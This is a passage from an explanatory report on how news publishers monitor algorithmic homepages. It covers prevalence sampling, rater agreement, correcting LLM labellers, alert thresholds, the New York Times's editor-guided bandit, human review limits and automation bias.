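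Quick returns are clicks after which the reader comes back within seconds. Facebook looked for clickbait in 2014 by checking how long people spent on an article and how its clicks compared with its shares, according to AdExchanger. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) describes how WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, trained its Top Stories recommender on "valid reads", clicks that led to enough reading time. In a seven-day test on nearly 5 million users, this raised the click-through rate by 1.9 per cent, so filtering out bad clicks needn't reduce clicks overall. However, a publisher that trains its ranker on valid reads can no longer use quick returns as an independent check.

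At most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted, only a few per cent of users ever used controls such as "see less like this". Some of those users are trying to suppress a rival's posts, so platforms limit how much any one person's reports count. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to look at the page, but because so few people complain, a steady number is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

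Surveys can ask about the whole page as well as single items. YouTube has asked visitors whether their homepage had too many "clickbait" videos or too many videos from celebrities. Answers to narrow questions like these change more readily when the ranking changes than answers to general ones. Facebook's staff found that overall satisfaction was often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

### Held-out groups

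A held-out group is a random set of visitors who keep seeing the old page for months while everyone else gets the new one. If the new page gets more clicks but makes readers trust the site less, its readers should gradually return less often than the held-out group.

Most changes don't need such a long test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Participants agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between a short test and a long one. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months 95 per cent of the time.

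The exceptions tend to be changes to content quality, which is what a publisher worried about clickbait is testing. Facebook removed its clickbait terms, which raised activity at first but lowered it after two years. Bing's engineers deliberately made its search results worse and found that people at first put more effort into refining their queries, but then lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook sent fewer notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

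Participants also reported that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a one-week test captures only 15 per cent of it, and a two-week test 28 per cent. Short tests also over-represent frequent visitors and leave out readers who have already given up on the site.

Long comparisons have drawbacks. Engineers keep changing the new page while the test runs, so the result covers a bundle of changes, and the held-out readers miss any real improvement. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that a few are enough to check whether a faster measure predicts the outcome. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes grading faster measures by how closely they follow the long-term result and how often they match its direction, with users grouped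 by how active they are.

### Measuring prevalence

An editor would want to know how much of what readers saw was sensational or off-brand, and prevalence comes closest to measuring this. It takes more work than the other measures because people have to agree on what "sensational" and "off-brand" mean.

The publisher first writes the standard for raters to apply. It could, for instance, call a headline sensational if a reader who trusted it would expect a more serious, surprising or intimate story than the article contains. Raters need to see the article as well as the headline and picture to judge this. Off-brand content needs a separate rule, with examples of borderline cases. Writing clear rules is worth the effort. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text labelling from 14 political science papers and found that clarifying a vague set of instructions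 reduced disagreement among people and among capable language models.

Next, the publisher samples impressions and not articles. Of 1,000 articles in a pool, 10 might be sensational, which is 1 per cent. If those 10 receive 50,000 of the page's million impressions, readers meet sensational content 5 per cent of the time. In symbols,

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of impressions of article j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the article breaks the standard and 0 if it doesn't. Meta's *Prevalence*, the company's published method, gives the same reason for sampling views of posts, that one post might reach a million people and another nobody.

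Raters should work blind, because a rater who knows an item came from last week's new algorithm, or had a high click-through rate, may look harder for faults. The publisher can hide the date and source of each impression, and mix in items from earlier periods to check whether the raters have become stricter.

At least two people should label the same items independently, and the publisher should check how often they agree beyond chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

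κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the target is rare. Two raters who each flag 2 per cent of items at random will agree on 96.1 per cent of them, because they both leave nearly everything unflagged. If they agree on 97 per cent, kappa is only 0.23. In 1,000 items, each rater has flagged 20, and only five of those are the same.

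Low agreement often means that the categories are too fine. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people independently labelled the sentiment of 153 items. Kappa was 0.37 with three categories and rose to 0.78 when these were merged into two. Most of the disagreement had been over whether news of the official response was neutral or positive. Experienced editors also disagree. For *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) asked 27 editors from European public broadcasters to score 30 articles for qualities such as depth. The scores for an article typically spanned about two points on a scale with a maximum of five. When two reviewers disagree at Meta, a third person breaks the tie.

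Finally, the publisher reports a confidence interval with the estimate. If raters find 76 sensational impressions in a random sample of 3,800, prevalence is 2.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. Without the interval, a manager who sees 2.0 per cent one week and 2.3 the next may conclude that prevalence has risen, when chance could easily explain the difference.

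### How many impressions to label

To compare two periods, the publisher needs this many labelled impressions in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prevalences before and after. The value 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, which limits false alarms to one comparison in 20 when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.0001 gives about 3,800.

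| Rise to detect | Labels needed per period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |

At 30 seconds each, 3,800 labels take 32 hours, or 64 if two people label everything. A small pool needs far less work. Yahoo's editors in 2011 could have labelled all 50 or so packages and taken the impression counts from the log to get an exact figure without sampling.

The publisher can use the formula to detect a rise in prevalence, but not to explain it. If one popular article with a lurid headline gets 1 per cent of the week's impressions, that article alone raises prevalence from 2 to 3 per cent. The rise is real, but it is poor evidence that the ranking has changed.

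Platforms need fewer labels when they sample more heavily where violations are likely. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube does this for videos that break its rules. In an invented example, a rough classifier marks 10 per cent of impressions as risky. Of those, 15 per cent are sensational, compared with 0.56 per cent of the rest, so overall prevalence is again 2 per cent. The publisher labels 1,900 impressions from each group, then weights the risky group's rate by 0.1 and the other group's by 0.9. The 3,800 labelled impressions now include nearly 300 sensational items instead of 76, and the estimate is as precise as one from 6,500 impressions chosen at random.

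Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses the method daily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that it multiplied the number of violations in a sample of a given size by 6 to 11. In their simulations, an outdated classifier widened the interval but didn't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for how the sample was drawn. Relying much too heavily on the classifier's score made the interval nearly three times as wide as moderate use did.

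### Correcting an automated labeller

A language model can label far more items than people can. Pinterest's model labels over a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But when the target content is rare, wrongly flagged items and missed items don't cancel out, which skews the estimate of how common that content is.

Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of sensational items that the labeller flags, and specificity is the share of other items that it correctly leaves alone. The true prevalence is then

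true = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two authors who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a labeller with 90 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity flags 5 per cent of impressions, the true figure is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3 per cent. Out of 10,000 impressions:

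| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 207 | 23 | 230 |
| Not sensational | 293 | 9,477 | 9,770 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The labeller correctly classifies 97 per cent of ordinary items, but more than half its flags are wrong because ordinary items are so much more common than the ones it should flag. Dobi and colleagues therefore adjust the model's instructions mainly to reduce false flags, and worry less about missed items.

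The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. The same 5 per cent flag rate implies a true prevalence of 1.2 per cent if the labeller's specificity is 96 per cent, and 3.4 per cent if it is 98 per cent. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, the publisher needs people to label about 4,500 ordinary items. Those items should come from the same random sample of impressions, because easy examples would make the labeller look more accurate than it is.

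Trends in the flagged share are easier to trust than its level, as long as the labeller's error rates stay constant. In that case, a rise in true prevalence from 2 to 3 per cent moves the flagged share from 4.7 to 5.6 per cent. A new version of the model can change the error rates suddenly, making the flagged share jump even if the content on the page has not changed. Pinterest therefore keeps to fixed model versions where it can, and retests any new version on items that experts have already labelled. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In this example the false-flag rate is three fifths of the measured prevalence, so the correction would apply.

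### How well language models label news

Recent models are good at sorting articles by subject and source. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), a model that separated entertainment gossip from other genres, including hard news, agreed with two people's joint verdict on 372 of 400 articles. A publisher could use such a model to count off-brand items. *NewsBench* (2026) compared an AI judge's assessments of news sources with those of experts. The judge's F1 score, which combines missed items and false flags and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for spotting state-controlled sources and 0.75 for placing sources in six categories.

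*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that, on political texts, recent models agreed with trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and that the same borderline texts were difficult for both. A publisher can therefore run several models and send an editor the items on which the models disagree.

Clickbait has been harder to detect. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that general models given only a short instruction had difficulty identifying it reliably, and that specialised training still helped. In *What Makes You CLIC* (2025), Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues also found that a smaller model trained on labelled Croatian headlines beat general ones. They classed nearly half the headlines as clickbait, which suggests a broader definition than most publishers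 would want for an alarm. Both papers predate the current generation of models, so the gap may have narrowed. A publisher can check this cheaply by testing a current model on a few hundred of its own headlines.

Agreement of 93 per cent is too low for measuring a category that makes up 2 per cent of impressions, because errors on 7 per cent of items would outnumber the items in that category. The direction of the errors matters too. The model in the Bangladesh study agreed closely with the final human labels but missed about 17 per cent of the articles that blamed somebody for the outbreak, so its counts of blame were minimums. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to treat the model as part of the measuring instrument, with biases of its own. Mel and Noir found a promising match between eight models' ratings and their editors', but they could compare the models only with the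 editors' average, and the editors disagreed with one another.

### Alert thresholds and breaking news

An alert should fire only when a change is large enough for the sample to detect reliably. With 3,800 labels a week and a normal prevalence of 2 per cent, chance alone will produce a rise of 0.3 points or more about one week in six, and staff will soon ignore an alert set at that level. Pinterest compares seven-day averages and contacts a named member of staff when the change exceeds the minimum its sample can detect. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, that threshold is a relative change of 5 to 6.5 per cent.

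More lines on the dashboard mean more false alarms. Six measures for each of ten groups of readers make 60 lines, and at the 5 per cent level an average of three will trigger false alerts at each check. Setting the threshold at three standard errors cuts this to about one false alarm in every six checks.

Breaking news sets off several alarms at once, even when the ranking is not at fault. After a plane crash, one topic takes over the page, readers return quickly to check for updates, and an automated labeller may mistake accurate descriptions of a horrifying event for sensationalism. With fixed thresholds, the publisher can't separate these effects from those of the ranking. It can separate them by showing a small random group of readers the stories in an order chosen by an editor. Both groups see the crash coverage on the same day, so the difference between them shows what the ranking added.

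Small differences take many labels to detect, and Pinterest has found a cheaper way. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, sort posts into bands by a classifier's score. A language model labels a sample from each band once for the whole site, and the prevalence in any group is then

prevalence = Σ (band's share of the group's impressions × labelled rate in the band)

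The shares come from the log, so the company can recalculate the figure every day for about 100 experiments without paying for more labels. In one experiment, labelling a sample from each group gave 3.83 and 3.67 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance. The cheaper method gave a lower figure for the changed group on ten days in a row, by 4.2 per cent on average. If the change had no real effect, the difference would be in the same direction on all ten days only about once in 500 tries.

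The method is less reliable when engineers use the same classifier to change the page. In another experiment, they removed posts that scored above a cut-off. The score bands showed falls of 27 per cent in one category and 36 per cent in another, while the language model's labels showed falls of 19 and 24 per cent. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the score bands made the change look more effective in both categories.

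When an alert fires at Pinterest, staff first run the labeller again on the same items, then send experts the ones that contributed most to the rise. The cause is sometimes a labelling mistake or an ambiguous policy, and sometimes a new kind of harmful content. Staff treat the rise as real only after this check, and who then changes the page is decided separately.

### Breakdowns and rare, serious items

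A prevalence of 2 per cent might mean that every reader sees a little sensational content, or that a tenth of readers see 11 per cent while the rest see 1 per cent. A personalised ranker is likely to produce the second pattern, because it shows more sensational content to people who have clicked on it before. Breakdowns by age, country and past reading can reveal such differences. Pinterest stores each sampled item's impressions by group, so it can use one daily sample for every breakdown.

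Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. A group that makes up a tenth of the audience has 380 of the 3,800 labels, so an estimate of 2 per cent for that group has an interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. To narrow the interval, the publisher can combine several weeks or take extra samples from the groups it worries about most. It can also count how many people saw at least one sensational item. At 30 impressions a day and 2 per cent prevalence, 45 per cent of readers would see one each day if the items were spread evenly, and far fewer would if the items were concentrated among certain readers.

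Random samples are nearly useless for finding items that are rare but serious. MSN's photograph of the wrong singer, for example, appeared on one article. If a mistake like that accounts for one impression in a million, a sample of 3,800 has a 0.4 per cent chance of including it. Even if the sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.08 per cent, or 28,000 impressions a day on a page with 35 million. Meta publishes only an upper limit of this kind for its rarest violations.

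Staff therefore have to search the page for names in the day's most sensitive stories, check pictures against captions, and read complaints. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a reason to keep both measures. Reports help only if somebody reads them. Internal documents described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a reprint of the reporters' stories, show that by 2023 Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96 per cent of roughly 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters' messages.

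Searches and reports can't replace the sample either, because they count only what staff found. Facebook (2021) noted the same problem with its own figures. Its software had found over 97 per cent of known violating posts before users reported them, but that figure left out posts that both the software and users had missed. The company therefore called prevalence its most important measure.

### When clicks crowd out everything else

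Clicks, CTR, page views, clicks per visit and advertising income usually rise together. A manager who sees all five on a dashboard beside a single measure of satisfaction may think that five pieces of evidence outweigh one, even though the five measure nearly the same thing. Yahoo's 2011 dashboard showed editors clicks in great detail, but they had to supply every other consideration themselves. Combining all the measures into one weighted score doesn't solve the problem, because a large gain in clicks can cancel a loss of satisfaction, which Spotify's rule doesn't allow.

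Guardrails can also protect revenue or clicks instead of users. According to the Reuters stories reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, a Meta document from February 2025 barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. A publisher could make a milder version of this mistake by letting clicks fall by no more than 1 per cent while setting no limit on how far satisfaction can fall.

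### When a guardrail becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to guardrails as well. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how this might happen with return visits. Past experiments show that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, so a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people are then active after seven days, but this no longer reliably predicts whether they will be active after 60.

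Reuters found a more serious case in Japan, where officials in 2024 were judging Meta's efforts against scams by searching its public library of adverts. Meta's staff identified the words and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts they found. The documents' term for this was managing "prevalence perception". Within months the searches returned almost no scam adverts, and a Japanese politician praised the improvement. Stone replied that the deleted adverts also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. That would be true of the adverts that matched those searches, but the searches couldn't show how many other scam adverts remained.

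Even when staff work honestly towards a target, they can improve the measured figure more than the content it is meant to reflect. In 2022 Facebook's staff regarded its published lists of most-viewed posts as free of low-quality content. Allen, in *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, applied his own tests to the same lists and found that posts from anonymous accounts, copied posts and posts spread by networks of accounts were about as common as before. Facebook's staff had been working to meet the company's definition of quality, which differed from Allen's.

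A publisher can make its guardrails harder to game by drawing a new random sample each time and having people whose bonuses don't depend on the result label it. If the Japanese officials had been able to sample the adverts that people in Japan saw, Meta's staff could not have known in advance which ones to remove.

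## Human review: where people intervene and what limits them

A dashboard can show that a page is getting worse, but a person still has to change it. People can intervene before an article enters the candidate pool, while readers are seeing it, or after the figures show harm. Intervening early protects more readers but requires checking thousands of harmless articles.

### Where people can step in

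The example here is a hypothetical homepage that receives 20,000 articles a day and serves 100 million impressions. The delays and costs below are rough estimates for a site of that size.

| Intervention | Delay | Main cost | Impressions covered | What it catches best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting sources and articles to the pool | None for readers | A few hours per source, or two minutes per article | All | Unreliable publishers and off-brand subjects |
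| Checking before prominent display | Minutes | Two to ten minutes per article | Most, if a few articles get most of the traffic | Misleading items about to reach a large audience |
| Pinning or demoting live items | Minutes to hours | An editor on shift, and some lost clicks | The positions that editors watch | Neglected news, and items that events have made unsuitable |
| Auditing a sample | Days to weeks | 32 hours for 3,800 labels | A tiny share, which represents the rest | Gradual changes in the mix |
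| Rolling back a model | Minutes to do, days or months to justify | Whatever the new model had gained | All later ones | Faults in the ranking itself |

Vetting publishers for admission to the pool takes far less time than vetting articles. A site that spends three hours on each publisher can vet 1,000 of them in 3,000 hours and then only needs to recheck them occasionally, whereas checking every article takes 667 hours every day. But vetting publishers lets some lurid headlines through, as at Yahoo, and neither check controls the mix of articles that each reader sees.

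An editor must approve a new article before the software displays it prominently. Until then, the software limits the article to 20,000 impressions, so a misleading headline reaches thousands of people instead of millions. This check comes too late for a court report that names a protected witness, which can do its harm in the first hundred impressions.

Editors can pin, demote or remove an item on the live page within minutes, as Yahoo's did in 2011 when they showed everyone a story that the ranking had put low. But editors may not see the most lurid stories, because a personalised homepage may show them only to readers who have clicked on such stories before.

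Prevalence sampling is slower. A sample of 3,800 from a week's 700 million impressions covers about one in 184,000. It can reveal that sensational content has risen from 2 to 3 per cent of impressions, but only after people have seen it.

Engineers can restore an earlier model in minutes once everyone agrees that the new one is at fault, but this fails if the earlier model has the same fault. The German news site's algorithm stopped receiving new clicks on 1 January because of a line of code from the year before, so restoring December's version would not have fixed it. Switching to the editor's order would have worked. Clicks on a faulty model's recommendations also stay in the log, and a restored model that trains on them may learn some of the same behaviour unless engineers exclude those days.

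### How The New York Times combines editors with a bandit

Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), by the Times data scientist Zhen Yang, describes a homepage that uses several of these controls at once. The newspaper publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on the homepage. By October 2024, algorithms were helping to fill nearly half of the page, one module (a block of stories) at a time. In AI Loves Data's *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, a member of the recommendations team explains that the paper keeps its editors' judgement mainly for top stories and breaking news, because swapping stories in every part of the page several times a day is a lot of work for people.

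Each module starts with a pool of stories, which editors pick by hand or software collects using rules the editors write. A contextual bandit, the same type of algorithm as LinUCB, then ranks the pool by likely engagement, using information such as a reader's location and reading history.

The ranking also accounts for how important editors think each story is. Either editors rank the stories in the pool, or software infers each story's importance from how long it has held a prominent position on the homepage. Inference saves editors time, but it works only if people chose those positions. If the bandit had chosen them, a story could be rated important because it got clicks. According to UXDX's *Data Science at The New York Times*, an account of a talk by one of the newspaper's data scientists, the team checks the inferred rankings with editors and doesn't treat the scores as truth.

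Yang's article gives no formula for combining importance with the bandit's estimate. A simple one would be

score = expected CTR in per cent + w × importance

where importance runs from 0 to 1. With invented numbers:

| Story | Expected CTR | Importance | Score if w = 4 | Score if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court ruling | 2% | 0.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Soup recipe | 5% | 0.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Interview with an actor | 6% | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

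The ruling comes last with a weight of 4 and first with a weight of 6. It overtakes the interview at 5, where a full point of importance counts as much as five extra clicks per 100 impressions. Even at 6, a film enthusiast with a 9 per cent chance of clicking on the interview would see it first, with a score of 9.6. Importance scores make readers more likely to see the ruling but don't guarantee that they will.

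Editors can pin a story, which keeps it at the top for all readers until an editor unpins it. They found this too blunt, so the Times team built "exposure boosting". A boosted story also starts at the top, but it moves down at a rate the editors choose until the bandit algorithm takes over again. The Times also sets "exposure minimums", a number of impressions that every story receives before the algorithm can demote it. This gives an article that scores badly at first a chance to recover, but it leaves fewer impressions for the algorithm to allocate by clicks. In a module with 12 stories and 2 million impressions a day, a minimum of 50,000 each would commit 30 per cent of the impressions. Engineers and editors set the minimum together, using A/B tests to measure the trade-off.

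Other rules move a story down once a reader has read it, or has seen it several times without clicking. The Times treats those repeated views as lack of interest, which is usually reasonable. But someone who reads a headline about a ceasefire and moves on may have learned all they wanted to know, so a story can be worth its place without getting a click.

The filters hid stories that journalists had already read, which unexpectedly left them unable to tell whether their own stories were on the homepage. The team built a browser extension that lets editors preview each module, see all the stories eligible for it and compare the versions under test. Another tool alerts editors when a story joins the pool or its headline changes. The headline alert is especially useful for catching sensational material, because someone may replace a plain headline with a sensational one after an editor has approved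 the article.

The Times made the algorithm permanent in its prominent features module in spring 2024. Editors then made a third fewer daily updates, and engagement rose. These results come from the team that built the system, and they don't show whether readers were more satisfied. The pool of articles was also unusually safe because it held only one newsroom's work. A site that licenses articles from a thousand publishers could copy the pins and minimums without getting the same protection.

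### What a small team can check

One editor could look at all 250 of the Times's daily stories for two minutes each in a little over eight hours. On the invented homepage with 20,000 articles, three editors working at the same pace for six hours each can check only 540, or 2.7 per cent. If they pick at random, those articles will make up about 2.7 per cent of what readers see.

They can do much better if traffic is concentrated. Suppose that the second most-shown article gets half as many impressions as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on, a pattern called Zipf's law. Checking the k most-shown of N articles then covers

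share of impressions = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

For 540 articles out of 20,000, this is 6.87/10.48, or 66 per cent.

| Articles checked | Impressions covered, random order | Impressions covered, most-shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 28% |
| 108 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 540 | 2.7% | 66% |
| 7,000 | 35% | 90% |

If the same team spent ten minutes on each article instead of two, it would check only 108, but these would still account for half of all impressions. Rushing through a longer list therefore gains little. Covering 90 per cent of impressions would take 13 such teams.

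The result depends on how traffic is distributed across articles. If impressions fell only with the square root of rank, a pattern closer to that of a heavily personalised page, the top 540 articles would account for just 16 per cent of impressions. A publisher should calculate its own figure from its logs before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

The team also has to know in advance which articles will be popular. It uses the ranker's forecasts to decide which articles to review first, and the gate at 20,000 impressions stops any popular article the forecasts missed. If impressions follow Zipf's law, about 480 articles a day would reach the gate, which is within the team's capacity.

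Popularity alone is a poor guide to where the faults are. A better order uses

priority = expected impressions × chance of a fault × seriousness

| Article | Expected impressions | Chance of a fault | Seriousness | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court report that may name a protected witness | 20,000 | 5% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Story about a celebrity's illness | 300,000 | 10% | 1 | 30,000 |
| Photo gallery from a new contributor | 50,000 | 40% | 1 | 20,000 |
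| National weather forecast | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2,000 |

Readers will see the forecast 100 times as often as the court report, but an editor should check the court report first, before anyone sees it. The figure of 50 reflects a moral judgement that one impression exposing a witness is as bad as 50 carrying an exaggerated headline, and many editors would set the figure far higher.

Software will often estimate the chance of a fault. If editors check only the articles the software rates as risky, they will never discover which faults it misses. Spending a tenth of the day on randomly chosen articles, 54 in this case, would give them some chance of finding out. Editors will also miss some faults in the articles they check. If a team checks articles that account for 66 per cent of impressions and spots 80 per cent of the faults in them, it will intercept about 53 per cent of the impressions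 of faulty articles, assuming faults are equally common in checked and unchecked articles.

### Does a person have to do it?

People must monitor the page, the argument goes, because a ranker's output can't reveal a harm that its objective leaves out. Detecting that harm requires a standard that the ranker isn't maximising. People set that standard and revise it when something unforeseen goes wrong.

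The first two steps of the argument are sound. A ranker trained on clicks can only get better at predicting clicks, so the publisher needs some independent check. That check could use reader surveys or a language model that labels articles according to the publisher's written rules. Both are independent of clicks, and neither requires a person to read the articles. People must decide what counts as a fault, which is a good reason for them to write the rules and answer for them, but it doesn't show that they must also look at the page every day.

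Pinterest's language model applies the rules far faster and more cheaply than human reviewers, and recent models do about as well as trained coders on political texts. People are not very consistent either. The European broadcasters' editors gave different scores to the same articles.

However, a consistent labeller can make the same mistake every time. When 20 editors misjudge articles in different directions, some of their mistakes cancel out. A single model that mistakes every accurate account of a massacre for sensationalism will suppress all of them on every page where the publisher uses it. Publishers who supply the articles can also learn what one model accepts more easily than they can learn the tastes of 20 people. The evidence for using models to label articles is weaker for clickbait than for subjects and sources.

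This evidence supports letting models make the first pass over every article, count how often settled rules are broken, and sort the editors' queue. People should write and revise the rules, decide borderline cases, test the model against fresh samples, and handle rare cases where one error could do serious harm. They should also decide when to give up clicks to uphold a standard, because that depends on what the publisher wants its page to be. A model can advise on this, but someone has to review the advice to find out whether the publisher agrees with it.

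It is less clear whether editors or a model would be better at noticing a fault that no rule mentions, such as a cheerful travel feature on the day of a plane crash. A publisher could test this by having both independently review the same 500 articles each day for a month. A separate panel would then judge every flagged article and a random sample of the rest. If the model found nearly all the faults the editors found, including those no rule mentions, and found them sooner, the publisher could reduce daily human review to checking the model. If editors kept finding faults that the model missed, the publisher would know which kinds still need human review.

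### Deference, fatigue and bias

People who work with an automated aid often stop checking for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed the advice about two thirds of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

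Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong automated suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each of 50 breast scans. They told the radiologists that the suggestions came from AI and deliberately made some of them wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

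Neither experiment involved news, and an editor may trust her own taste in headlines more than a student trusts a cockpit display. But a publisher can easily guard against the problem by using the software's score to order the queue and hiding the score until the editor has made a judgement. The queue should include some articles that the software rated harmless, or the editor will learn that everything in it is suspect.

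Reviewers also miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. An editor checking random articles, 2 per cent of which are sensational, is in much the same position. Reviewing the riskiest articles first should help here too, since faults are much more common among them.

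Attention also fades quickly. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Reading articles is more varied than watching a dial, but the capacity example is probably still optimistic in assuming six hours of steady review. Short sessions would help, as would adding a few known violations to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

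Rest and training won't resolve every disagreement between reviewers. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan Conflict over Content Moderation Is More than Disagreement about Facts*, showed Americans false political headlines and asked what platforms should do about them. Even among people who agreed that a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. A review team drawn mostly from one party could therefore judge every fact correctly and still enforce a policy that half of the audience rejects. A written rule about when to remove false stories would at least let people outside the team see the policy and challenge it.

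### Editors who watch the clicks

The sociologist Caitlin Petre has studied how traffic figures affect newsrooms, and so how far editors remain an independent check on clicks. For *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), she did fieldwork at Gawker Media, The New York Times and Chartbeat, which sells newsrooms live traffic figures. Gawker displayed its most-read stories and its writers' rankings on large screens. Staff there found the figures hard to stop watching, and Petre compares Chartbeat's dashboard to a game that keeps workers trying to beat their last score. At the Times, most reporters had little access to the figures, and editors used them selectively.

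Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) compares two news sites, one in New York and one in Paris, that used similar software for tracking traffic in quite different ways. The New York editors openly pursued traffic but largely kept that job to themselves, and many of their writers ignored the numbers. The Paris journalists were more critical of clicks yet more preoccupied with them, partly because they saw a large audience as a sign that their work mattered to the public.

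Both books show that dashboards can turn editors into click-maximisers, and that a newsroom's habits affect how far this goes. Yahoo's homepage editors of 2011 were much like the editors they describe. But the books can't show that this happens everywhere, because they describe only a few organisations closely and don't measure how article selection changed.

A publisher can limit the influence of click-through rates on editors by having one person judge whether a headline is sensational, without seeing its rate, and another monitor traffic. The publisher can also test for this influence by comparing editors' decisions with and without the rates. If editors approve more sensational headlines when they can see the rates, the rates are influencing the review meant to correct the algorithm.

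### The power to lose clicks

A sensational story at the top of the page may be the most profitable item on it. If an editor needs a manager's permission to remove it, and the manager's bonus depends on clicks, the manager may refuse or not answer until the evening, when most readers have gone.

The publisher can settle most such conflicts in advance by letting the editor on duty demote or remove items at once and explain afterwards, within a daily limit on lost clicks. On the earlier estimate, Yahoo's 2011 override lost about 4 per cent of a day's clicks, so a limit of 5 per cent would have allowed it. A larger loss would need approval from somebody responsible for both the journalism and the revenue. Unlawful or dangerous items should be exempt, so that an editor can remove a protected witness's name, for example, even after reaching the day's limit.

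The exposure minimums at the Times follow a similar principle. Editors and engineers measure the trade-off once and accept it, so nobody has to defend each unpopular story. Meta's documents describe the reverse, a limit on how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company, which left reviewers free to act only when little revenue was at stake.

Rollbacks need a separate rule, because editors see the faults but engineers control the model. It makes sense to let either group stop a new model and to require both to agree before it returns. If the model had raised clicks by 2 per cent, stopping it by mistake for a day would reduce that day's clicks by about 2 per cent. Leaving a bad model in place while the two departments argue could damage readers' trust, which is much harder to win back.

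Editors can also misuse this power by pinning stories that please the owner or burying ones that embarrass an advertiser. Each override should have a written reason and an expiry time, and people outside the team should review a sample of overrides. The expiry time also prevents a pinned story from staying at the top because someone forgot to unpin it.

### What Europe's Digital Services Act requires

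Everyone with authority in these arrangements works for the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds an outside check on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) summarises these platforms' main duties, and Verfassungsblog (2023) explains how the law applies to recommender systems.

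| Article | Platforms covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms in general | State the recommender's main parameters in plain language, and any options for changing them |
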